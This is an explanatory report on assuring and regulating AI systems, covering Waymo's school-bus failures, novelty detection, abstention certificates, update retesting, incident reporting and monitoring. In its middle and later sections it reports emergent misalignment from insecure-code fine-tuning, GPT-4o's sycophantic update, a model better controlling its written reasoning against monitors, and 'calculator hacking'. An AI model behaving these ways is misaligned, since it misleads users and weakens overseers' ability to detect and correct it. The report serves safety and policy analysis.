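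In November 2026, NHTSA replaced its investigation with a "recall query" covering 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA hasn't published the total, but if it includes the 14 incidents that Austin recorded before Waymo's letter, at least 15 came after the fix. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Later changes may therefore have worked, although violations don't always lead to citations.

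One of the later incidents involved a different kind of failure, a mistake by a remote assistant. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US transport accident investigator, says that an empty Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a bus on 12 January. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human-driven cars also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

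In this case the car did detect that it needed help, but its fallback was a person, who made a mistake. A better fallback would have accounted for which mistake was worse. Waiting unnecessarily behind a parked bus wastes about a minute, while driving past children can kill one. The car could have stayed put until the stop arms folded in or a second person agreed that it was safe to go.

The car was on an ordinary street on a school morning, in clear weather and on a dry road. Nothing about the time, place or weather would have indicated that it had left its operating conditions, which were too broad for what it could do.

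Austin's schools had proposed narrower limits. In November 2025 they asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025), and they were still asking in January. Enforcing that limit takes only a clock, and doing so would have prevented nearly all of these incidents. Waymo would also have lost more than eight hours of business a day, including both rush hours.

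Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Really Different with AI?* that developers can't foresee every situation, so they need to monitor their cars on the road and, in severe cases, take the whole fleet off the road until they have fixed the problem. Banning Waymo's cars during school hours would have been a milder restriction of the same kind. It seems reasonable for the months when nobody could show that the fix worked, even though some people who would otherwise have taken a Waymo would have driven past stopped school buses themselves.

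In June 2026 Waymo recalled its software again, this time for a problem that didn't involve school buses. The software might let cars enter freeway construction zones and drive in them, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). A car can use its fallback for closed lanes only if it detects that a lane is closed.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

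Nobody can list all unfamiliar inputs in advance, so developers also build detectors for them. A detector usually gives each input a score and flags it when the score passes a threshold. The score might be based on how unsure the model is, how far the input lies from the training examples in the model's internal representation, or how much several models disagree.

A system can also predict its next sensor readings and treat a large error as a surprise. Bloomfield and Rushby like this idea but point out a weakness. A car that can't see a white truck against clouds will neither predict the truck nor see it, so it will register no surprise before hitting it.

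Even a good detector raises many false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 95% of those and 5% of the familiar ones. It will flag 95 unfamiliar requests and 495 familiar ones, so about five in six alarms will be false. Raising the threshold for flagging a request would reduce false alarms but let more unfamiliar requests through.

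Fang, Li and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that no algorithm can, in general, learn to detect every kind of novelty. In their setting, a learner trains only on familiar examples. It then gets a mixture in which a share α comes from an unknown source, and for each input it must either answer or call it unfamiliar. Detection counts as learnable if one algorithm, given enough familiar examples, gets close to the lowest achievable error whatever the unknown source is.

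This fails when the same input could come from either source. Suppose a model has learned to identify dog breeds and receives a blurry photo that could show a husky or a wolf. Let *f*(*x*) be how common such a photo *x* is among familiar inputs, and *u*(*x*) how common it is among unfamiliar ones. If the model would name the right breed for a dog, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, it should answer only when:

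(1 − α) *f*(*x*) > α *u*(*x*)

The training examples provide information about *f* but none about α or *u*, so adding more dog photos doesn't help. A model that answers will do badly where wolves are common, and one that declines will do badly where they are rare.

Fang and colleagues show that many kinds of learner fail to detect unfamiliar inputs even when the sources of familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. But they prove that detection is learnable under some restrictions on what those inputs can be. A developer that has tested its detector on images from a new type of scanner can therefore reasonably claim that it recognises those images as unfamiliar, but not that it recognises every kind of unfamiliar input. A regulator should ask which kinds the detector was tested on.

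### Declining to answer

A system can also abstain, or decline to act, whenever its answer looks unreliable, whether or not the input is unfamiliar. Precision and coverage describe how well abstention works. Precision is the share of the system's answers that are correct, and coverage is the share of cases it answers. A system can usually raise its precision by answering less often.

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculate how much data a developer needs to certify such a system. Suppose that at least 90% of its answers have to be correct, and that the developer accepts a 5% risk of certifying a system that falls short. It checks *n* answers and finds *E* errors. The system gets its certificate if one with an error rate of exactly 10% would do this well no more than 5% of the time:

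P(Bin(*n*, 0.10) ≤ *E*) ≤ 0.05

Here Bin(*n*, 0.10) is the number of errors in *n* independent answers that are each wrong with probability 10%. With 179 answers, a system passes if it makes at most 11 errors. A system with a true error rate of 5% makes about nine errors on average and has about an 80% chance of passing.

A system that is safe on average may still be unsafe for one tool or one group of patients, so a regulator may want a certificate for each. With fifty groups, the developer has to split the 5% risk among them, leaving 0.1% for each. The table shows how many answers the developer needs for each group to have an 80% chance of passing.

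| Groups | True error rate | Answers per group | Answers in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 | 179 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 | 22,500 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 | 670,350 |

The number of answers needed per group rises fairly slowly as groups are added, and even 500 groups would need only 600 answers each. A system close to the limit needs far more answers, because it takes a lot of data to tell 9% from 10%. A system can therefore meet the limit and still fail to get a certificate. These numbers count only the answers a system gives, so one that declines half of its cases needs about twice as many cases in total.

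A developer needs less data if it merges small groups, but a certificate for the merged group may hide poor performance in one of them. In one experiment, on sorting users' requests to an assistant, forbidding merges between subject areas reduced coverage by 17 to 25 percentage points and left, on average, at least six of the 18 areas with no certified service. It still seems right for a regulator to fix the important groups in advance, since otherwise developers could choose groupings that make their systems look good. But the burden would fall mostly on users with rare needs, who would get no answer.

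Priye and colleagues also measured coverage for four other tasks, using a single certificate for each.

| Task | Accuracy if it always answers | Coverage at 80% precision | Coverage at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls by an AI agent | 83% | 79% | 17% |
| Content moderation | 89% | 100% | 97% |
| Skin lesion classification | 86% | 100% | 52% |
| Recommendations | 76% | 65% | 32% |

The agent used Qwen2.5-14B, a small model by 2026 standards, and a stronger model would probably do better. Even so, 90% is a low target for an agent that makes payments, and this agent could meet it only by handing back five out of six calls. When each of four tool categories had its own certificate, coverage fell to 9%.

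All these certificates assume that real use resembles the certification data. When the team raised the share of requests outside the assistant's scope to 30%, the precision of a gate they had already set fell to 75.3%. Correcting for the new mix raised precision to 93.5%, but the assistant then answered only 45.5% of requests.

The results were worse when only the right answers changed. The team simulated this by turning some confident, correct answers into errors. At a severity of 5%, new labels restored precision to 91.3%, but coverage roughly halved. At 10%, the system could no longer get a certificate and declined everything. A monitor that checked a sample of the traffic detected a shift of 2.5% within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time. Most such shifts would go undetected over that period, and the system would keep giving wrong answers under a certificate that was no longer valid.

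A system can abstain on part of its output instead of withholding all of it. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that keeps an AI-written medical summary and flags the sentences a clinician should check. The researchers set it so that at most 15% of summaries would contain an unflagged unsupported sentence. Across five sets of documents, it flagged 8–24% of the sentences and caught 83–95% of those that a stronger AI model judged unsupported.

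Finding what a summary had left out was harder. For long hospital discharge records, the tool sent about two-thirds of the original sentences back for review, so the clinician still has to do much of the work the summary was meant to save. But in a small study of 75 reviews, it raised the share of omissions covered from 50% to 79% without making the reviews longer. This guarantee also assumes that new documents come from the same population as the old ones.

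### Simple guards around an unpredictable model

A detector or an abstention score usually depends on machine learning too, so it is hard to assure for the same reasons as the model. Bloomfield and Rushby would put simpler, conventional parts around the model to act as guards. A guard checks each action the model proposes and overrides the dangerous ones, so engineers need to assume very little about the model.

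Their clearest example is a drone that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can check its position, and an ordinary guidance system can take over at the edge. It doesn't matter how strangely the AI behaves inside the block, provided that nothing there can be harmed.

Self-driving cars are harder to guard because their guards depend on accurate information about where people are. If a guard relies on the AI's picture of the road and the AI has missed a pedestrian, the guard will approve driving straight ahead. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona hit a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road. Its sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard using the same information could not have checked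 the car's route against hers.

The guard could have its own simple sensors, such as a radar connected to the brakes. Engineers could assure such a guard, but it would be crude. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, tests of the emergency braking systems available in 2024 found them somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and useless against side-on collisions at junctions. A guard that braked hard for harmless objects, such as cardboard boxes, would also create new dangers.

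The guard could also use a second, different AI. If each AI failed once in 10,000 cases and the failures were independent, both would fail together only once in 100 million. But no feasible amount of testing could establish that the failures are independent, and there is good reason to doubt it, because a scene that is hard for one AI is likely to be hard for the other.

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest layers, as in a nuclear power station. One AI drives the car, a second AI watches for danger and intervenes gently, and a simple backup brakes hard if both fail. The assurance comes from the backup, and the second AI is meant to keep the backup's interventions rare enough for passengers to tolerate. They also suggest having several simple backups for narrower conditions, such as radar braking in traffic and longer-range cameras on highways. The car then has to recognise which conditions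 apply. Telling a highway from a traffic jam seems feasible, but recognising a school bus that is letting children off seems less so.

Changing the surroundings can be easier than improving the guard. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a driverless shuttle on its own track needs no sophisticated perception. Similarly, a school bus could broadcast a radio signal whenever its stop arm is out. A very simple guard could then keep the car stopped, regardless of the AI's output or a remote assistant's judgment. Fitting every bus with a transmitter would take years, though, and the guard would not protect children crossing without a bus.

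### Operating conditions for a general-purpose model

Limits on roads and weather don't apply to a chatbot or an AI agent, which people can ask for almost anything. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the hazards of such a model depend on how people use it, so any general protection has to work for every use. A developer or deployer can still limit what the model is used for, what it can access and how long it acts on its own.

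| Limit | Example | What can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | No medical diagnosis | Mostly contracts, the model's training or another AI |
| Tools | It can search files but can't send email | Ordinary software |
| Permissions | It can spend up to $100 from one account | Ordinary software |
| Autonomy | It stops after 30 minutes and asks before deleting anything | Ordinary software and a person |

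Limits on use are the hardest to enforce because doing so requires interpreting the conversation. A user who describes a rash and asks whether to worry may or may not be asking for a diagnosis. A filter that decides this is itself an AI interpreting an unfamiliar message, so it has the same problem as the car's guard.

Limits on tools and permissions are much closer to the drone's fence. An agent without access to the payment system can't make a payment, whatever mistakes it makes. Engineers can check this without understanding the model, although the software enforcing the limits has to withstand an agent that may look for ways around it. Limits can also fail when they allow a combination of actions that may be harmless separately. For example, an agent that can both read private files and send messages can leak the files.

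Permissions also do little to ensure quality. An agent with permission to email customers can send them a correct answer or an insulting one. Conventional software can check some of a model's work, such as a schedule or code, but no such tool exists for legal advice or a condolence letter.

That leaves human approval, which depends on how closely people pay attention. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a well-known tendency for people supervising automation to either ignore it or trust it completely. Someone who approves 200 harmless requests a day will probably approve the next one even if it is harmful. It would be better for a system to ask rarely, and only before actions that are hard to undo.

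An agent also needs a safe way to stop, which may be harder to design than a car's. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's database may leave the database in a worse state than if the agent had finished or never started. The fallback therefore has to be part of the task, for example by keeping the old database until someone has checked the new one. A chatbot's usual fallback is to refuse, but refusing can harm a user who is in crisis and has nobody else to ask.

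### Whether the limits are worth their cost

The obvious objection is that a system limited to what it has been shown to do well will be much less useful. A general-purpose model is valuable largely because people can use it for things nobody planned. The safest agent in the experiments of Priye and colleagues would be one that never called a tool, and a taxi kept in the garage would never pass a school bus, but neither would do its job.

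The downside of a limit also depends on what people do when the system doesn't act. If a chatbot refuses a medical question, the user may ask a doctor, search the internet or do nothing. If a robotaxi stays off the road, a person drives instead. A regulator that counts only the system's own failures will tend to set limits that are too tight.

For most actions that can do serious and lasting harm, though, the limits seem well worth having. An agent that only summarises documents doesn't need access to payments, and asking before an agent deletes a customer's records takes a few seconds. Limits are less worthwhile where mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot, as in brainstorming, and also where only another unreliable AI can enforce the limits.

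A rule could require developers to declare operating conditions precisely enough for an outsider to check, and to state which of those conditions ordinary software enforces. It could also require them to test the fallback together with the people who will be part of it, such as Waymo's remote assistant in Michigan.

The regulator should also be able to narrow the conditions in which a system may operate quickly after a failure, without first proving the cause. It could then have kept Waymo cars off Austin's roads during school hours in November 2025. Waymo could have regained those hours by stopping correctly for 300 school buses in a row with a safety driver on board. By the rule of three, that would show with 95% confidence that its failure rate was below 1%.

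## Changing a model after it has been tested

Test results describe the version of a system that was tested. Developers update popular models often, and even a small update can change behaviour unrelated to its purpose. A rule that requires evidence before release must therefore also specify how much of that evidence a developer has to collect again after each change. American medical regulators let developers get future changes approved in advance. Developers of general-purpose models mostly rerun their tests and release the new version gradually, but both steps can miss serious failures.

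### Why old results may stop counting

Suppose a model has passed three million representative tests without a failure, which by the rule of three puts its failure rate below one in a million. The developer then updates it. If *d* is the share of uses in which the new version fails and the old one didn't, the new failure rate is at most:

3/*n* + *d*

To estimate *d*, the developer runs 3,000 tests on the new version and sees no failures. That puts *d* below 0.1%, a thousand times the old bound. But the same result would give the same bound for a previously untested model, so the three million old tests have added nothing. They help only if the developer has a separate reason to think the update left most behaviour unchanged.

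Engineers of conventional software can often trace what depends on the code they changed, but nobody can do that for a trained model. A system can also change while its model stays the same. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) points out that an agent's behaviour also depends on its prompts, memory, tools and workflows, some of which agents now edit themselves.

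### Emergent misalignment

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI reported that fine-tuning models on insecure code affected their behavior far beyond coding. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small dataset. The researchers fine-tuned several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Nothing in the data marked the code as insecure.

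After GPT-4o was fine-tuned on insecure code, it wrote insecure code, as expected. But when asked what it wished for, it sometimes answered that it wanted to kill humans who were dangerous to it. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that the fine-tuned model gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original almost never did. Researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

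The lower figure is fairer because the team picked the smaller set afterwards to showcase interesting behaviour, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. The team also ran a control, which Giordani (2025) describes in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*. When the requests said that the insecure code was for teaching or research, training on the same answers didn't cause the effect. The model had apparently learned from the implied motive as well as from the code.

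The change showed up unevenly, which is the most worrying result for anyone deciding which tests to repeat after an update. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and compared the result with that of a copy trained on secure code.

| Measure | Trained on insecure code | Trained on secure code |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers to eight open questions | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Accuracy on a deception test | 26.9% | 50.0% |
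| Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods | 63.5% | 83.0% |
| Refusals of harmful requests | 98.1% | 99.0% |

A developer that reran only the refusal test would have seen almost no change. Betley's team could also have missed the change, because their first test was to ask for a napalm recipe, and the model refused.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training models on incorrect advice in eight fields, from law to car maintenance. When they mixed good and bad examples, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. But a pattern of internal activity that they had linked to toxic characters rose when only 5% of the examples were bad, even though their behavioural tests still detected no misalignment. Examining a model's internal activity may therefore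 give an earlier warning than testing its behaviour. This kind of misalignment, at least, was easy to repair, as training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced the rate to 0.1%.

Further training can make a model misaligned even when the training data isn't harmful. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, describes a model trained on unusual aesthetic preferences. Of the model's coherent replies, 5.88% were misaligned, about the same rate as for models trained on insecure code in some other studies.

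However, Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. In five of the seven affected training runs, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. Training on reckless medical advice made all 12 models they trained on it misaligned, and early stopping worked much less well in that case. The study included only one closed model, GPT-4o, which is now old.

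The rates also depend heavily on the data, the questions and the grader. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 27% to 35% after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 13 training sets and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. A developer comparing two versions should therefore look at each behaviour separately.

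Researchers disagree about why new training data can make a model misaligned. Wang and colleagues think the data strengthens a villainous character that the model learned from its original training text. Giordani thinks it wears away earlier safety training. An experiment by Wang and colleagues counts against Giordani's explanation, because a version of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned about as easily as one with it.

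Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, interpret emergent misalignment as ordinary generalisation from the training data. They measured how far each test prompt lay from the new training data in the original model's internal representation. The closer the prompt, the more evil the updated model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil. If this holds up, a developer could work out before an update which old tests to repeat first. The correlation would not justify skipping the rest, because it is between averages over groups of prompts and is a weaker guide to any single prompt.

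These experiments show that an update's subject doesn't reliably predict what the update might change. Most of them used deliberately bad data, so they don't show how often ordinary updates go wrong.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, an ordinary update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively agreeable, or sycophantic. OpenAI had been updating GPT-4o's personality every few months, each time by combining many small changes to its training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the April version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

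OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. One of them rewarded the model for answers that earned a thumbs-up from users. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing changes separately can miss effects that appear only when they are combined.

The combined version then went through the usual review. Its scores on fixed sets of test questions generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and didn't mention sycophancy. The company decided to trust the users over the testers. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published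 specification for its models discouraged it.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because one of the things it counted was thumbs-up ratings, which the update had trained the model to earn. A good result was therefore likely whether or not the model had become better for users.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), users widely reported that the model was supporting even delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. That is quick, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

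Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block a launch over behaviour problems, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. The commitment on testers' judgement is probably the most valuable, because the next unexpected fault may not be sycophancy, and a person can notice that a model seems off even when nobody has written a test for the problem.

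### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has already had to deal with updates, because a manufacturer normally needs new permission before it makes a significant change to a medical device. *AEGIS*, a paper on governing medical AI, says that manufacturers generally lock their AI devices after authorisation. Locking a device keeps the test evidence applicable, but it also leaves known faults in place. As a compromise, the FDA can authorise a predetermined change control plan, which lets the manufacturer make the changes described in the plan without seeking new permission. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out the current, non-binding advice.

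First, the developer describes the changes it expects to make, such as retraining a lung-scan model on images from more hospitals. It writes a protocol for developing, testing and introducing each change, including the results the new version must achieve. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. The FDA reviews this plan together with the original device. Once the FDA authorises both, the developer can make the listed changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol.

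*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity (the shares of sick and healthy patients it classifies correctly). The developer didn't use any patient's data for both training and testing, so the model couldn't score well by recognising people. The developer also had to show that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

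Few manufacturers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%), though the two studies may have counted differently. Only 72% of the plans Dabek and colleagues examined had all four recommended elements on record (the three above and a way of notifying users), so outsiders often can't tell exactly what the FDA approved.

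A general-purpose model would fit this system badly. According to *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025), the FDA wants each plan to cover a limited number of specific changes. The FDA Group, a consultancy, lists new intended uses and new patient groups among the changes that generally don't belong in a plan. A new version of a chatbot may bring both. A plan also protects only the behaviours its tests measure, so if OpenAI had written one in 2024, it would probably have allowed the April update.

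Part of the idea could still transfer. Lonkar proposes that a developer freeze each new version and test it on fresh cases. The version must improve on at least one goal set in advance, and it must not lose more than a set amount on any protected ability on a list. The developer would measure those losses against a fixed older version as well as the latest one. Otherwise ten updates could each pass while losing one percentage point, for a total loss of ten.

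This takes a lot of testing. Lonkar uses Hoeffding's inequality, a cautious bound that works however the scores are distributed. Suppose each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, and on average the two versions score the same. Ruling out a loss of more than 0.01 with 95% confidence then takes

*n* = 2 ln(20) / 0.01² ≈ 60,000

cases, each run on both versions, for a single ability. With 50 protected abilities and the same overall risk of error, the number rises to about 138,000 for each. Sharper methods need far fewer cases when the two versions usually get the same score. Lonkar has tried the scheme only in a simulation, but a list of protected behaviours and a fixed reference version seem worth requiring even with looser margins.

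### When the law treats a model as new

Under the EU's AI Act, a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment. A change is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider defined and documented in advance don't count as substantial. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* compares this exception to the FDA's predetermined change control plans, but notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the provider's description must be. For most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, providers assess their own systems, so no regulator has to approve the planned changes.

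The definition is somewhat circular. For example, a company that retrains a hiring tool on warehouse jobs has to decide whether the tool still complies for office jobs, which it can't know without repeating much of the assessment it hopes to avoid.

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. This threshold is easy to check, but it has little to do with how much the model's behaviour changes. Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code can change a model's behaviour with a tiny fraction of that computing power.

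California's SB 53 requires a transparency report for each new frontier model and for each "substantially modified version" of an existing one, but it doesn't define that phrase, so the developer makes the first judgement about whether an update qualifies. Even if an update like GPT-4o's counted, the report would not have to mention flattery. New York's and Illinois's laws rely on the same kind of report.

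| Rule | What triggers new duties | What the developer must do | Who judges first |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change plan | A significant change outside the plan | Normally, apply again | The developer, under a plan the FDA approved |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A substantial modification | Repeat the conformity assessment | The provider |
| SB 53 | A new or substantially modified frontier model | Publish a transparency report | The developer |

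A legal threshold for retesting gives developers a reason to stay below it, for instance by splitting one large update into five small ones. Comparing each version with the last fully tested one would make splitting updates less useful. Requiring the full set of tests after every change would remove this incentive entirely, but it would delay urgent fixes, including fixes for failures that the tests had missed.

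### Releasing a version gradually

A developer can also release the new version to a small share of users first and watch for failures. If the new version fails on average once in *k* conversations and handles *N* conversations a day, then by the rule of three the developer has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure within about 3*k*/*N* days. At 100,000 conversations a day and one failure per 100,000, that is about three days.

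This assumes that somebody notices every failure. If people notice only a tenth of them, it takes 30 days to reach the same chance, and the system will have failed about 30 times by then.

A wider release finds the problem sooner. The table compares those 100,000 conversations with 10 million, again with a tenth of the failures noticed.

| | 100,000 conversations a day | 10 million conversations a day |
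|---|---|---|
| Time until a 95% chance of noticing a failure | 30 days | About 7 hours |
| Expected failures by then | 30 | 30 |
| Further failures if withdrawal takes a day | 1 | 100 |

A gradual release reduces the number of failures that occur after someone notices one, while the company is investigating and restoring the old version. It doesn't reduce the number before then. It helps most when failures are serious and withdrawal is slow, and helps little if the company moves to the next stage after a week regardless.

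A longer trial doesn't help detect failures that users don't recognise as failures. The small group that tried the April version of GPT-4o liked it, and another month of testing might only have produced more thumbs-up ratings. A longer trial could also miss a confident but wrong answer about a pension, which may do no visible harm for 20 years.

Some situations don't arise during the trial. A gradual release in June won't cover the January rush of tax questions, and a test on volunteers may not include many people in crisis. Attackers who find a weakness may wait to use it until the version is fully released. Other problems appear only when a system is widely used, such as drivers learning to cut in front of self-driving cars.

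Finally, a gradual release is useful only for failures that would be tolerable if they happened once. Lonkar notes that restoring an agent's old configuration doesn't reverse actions the agent has already taken outside the system, such as sending a payment. A developer also can't recall a model once it has published the weights. For such releases, and for any failure that could kill many people, the developer must have evidence that the model behaves as intended before anyone uses it.

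## Monitoring in use and reporting incidents

Monitoring means collecting evidence about a system while people use it. Real users, attackers and world events create situations that no tester imagined, and monitoring is often the only way to find out how the system handled them. But it can reveal a failure only after it has happened, so its value depends on how quickly somebody notices and acts. Lawmakers have set deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but most of these start when the developer becomes aware of the incident, so a developer that monitors badly can report later.

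### The parts of a monitoring system

Monitoring starts with a log. For an AI agent, a useful log records the user's request, the model's answer, every tool the agent used, and which version of the model was running. Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must record events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months is long enough to investigate most sudden failures, but too short for delayed harms, such as bad pension advice whose effects appear 20 years later.

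Nobody can read millions of conversations a day, so developers use other AI models to review them. Some of these monitors also read the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts. This can give an earlier warning than monitoring actions alone, because an agent may write that it lacks permission to open a file several steps before opening it. But the method works only while models reason openly, and OpenAI found in tests that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning.

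Reports from users and other outsiders catch some of what automated review misses. Cameras on Austin's school buses recorded Waymo's violations, and users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days of its release. But people can't report an error they don't recognise, and many who recognise one don't report it.

Drift measures look for changes in the mix of cases instead of individual failures. One that banks use for credit scores is the population stability index. If a kind of case *i* made up a share *e*ᵢ of the test data and now makes up a share *a*ᵢ of real use, the index is:

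Σ (*a*ᵢ − *e*ᵢ) ln(*a*ᵢ / *e*ᵢ)

Analysts often treat a population stability index above 0.25 as a large shift. If Portuguese questions rise from 10% to 50% of a chatbot's traffic and English ones make up the rest, the index is about 0.88. If messages from people in crisis rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1% of traffic, it is only about 0.02. A developer should therefore track rare but dangerous kinds of use separately. The index also doesn't detect changes in which answers are correct, and checking outcomes can be slow. Priye and colleagues found that a monitor usually missed a small shift in its first 2,000 checks.

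Someone then has to decide what each alert means and whether to restrict the system. That person might switch off one tool, return to an older version or withdraw the system. An alert is of little use if it goes to someone who has no authority to do any of these things or needs a day to find out how.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 100 of 10 million interactions are failures. A monitor that catches 99% of the failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless interactions will raise 99 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in 100 is real.

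More generally, let π be the share of interactions that are failures, *s* the share of failures that the monitor catches, and *f* the share of harmless interactions that it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are real is then:

π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)*f*)

When failures are this rare, a better catch rate hardly changes the result. Catching all 100 failures would add one true alarm. To make half of the alarms real, the developer would have to reduce *f* a hundredfold, to about one in 100,000.

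If a reviewer spends five minutes on each alarm, the 10,099 alarms take about 840 hours to review, which is an eight-hour day for 105 people. A service with 100 million interactions a day would need more than 1,000 reviewers, who would spend nearly all their time on harmless conversations. Reviewers who have just dismissed 80 false alarms may also look less closely at the next one.

The same monitor would do much better on a more common failure, such as "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.4. That occurs in about 35 of every 100,000 replies, and at that rate roughly a quarter of the monitor's alarms would be real. Monitoring is therefore better suited to measuring common failures than to finding one catastrophic failure among millions of conversations.

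A second, slower monitor could check whatever the first one flags. If it keeps 95% of the true alarms and only 1% of the false ones, reviewers get 94 real failures and about 100 false alarms, which is manageable. But the first monitor's false alarms are interactions that look like failures, so the second monitor will probably keep more than 1% of them. If it keeps 20%, reviewers still get about 2,000 false alarms.

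Longer agent runs make a monitor more likely to catch repeated violations, but also more likely to raise false alarms. If an agent breaks the rules 50 times, a monitor that catches each violation only 10% of the time will flag at least one with a probability of 99.5%, if its misses are independent. If the monitor also wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions, a harmless run of 1,000 actions has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. A developer can reduce false alarms by requiring several suspicious actions in one run before an alert goes out, but the monitor will then miss an agent that takes a single very harmful action.

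The original Epic sepsis model was a much weaker monitor, yet one in eight of the patients it flagged at Michigan had sepsis, because sepsis there was thousands of times more common than the failures in the example above.

Failures that a monitor misses raise no alarm, so the developer has to look for them separately. In the example, a random check would have to cover millions of interactions to have much chance of finding the one missed failure. Planting known failures and counting how many the monitor catches takes much less work. But this tests the monitor only on kinds of failure that somebody has thought of, and a monitor that catches 99% of those may catch a much smaller share of failures in a new situation.

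### What counts as an incident, and who must hear about it

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor these systems under a written plan. Providers must actively collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use the data to check that the system still complies with the Act. Where relevant, they must also look at how the system interacts with other AI systems. The European Commission proposed in the Omnibus to stop prescribing a harmonised monitoring plan. This would give companies more flexibility but make their plans harder to compare.

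Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, which are malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to someone's death or serious harm to their health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must tell the authority in the country where the incident happened as soon as it establishes a causal link to the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must also investigate the incident. Until it has informed the authority, it must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause.

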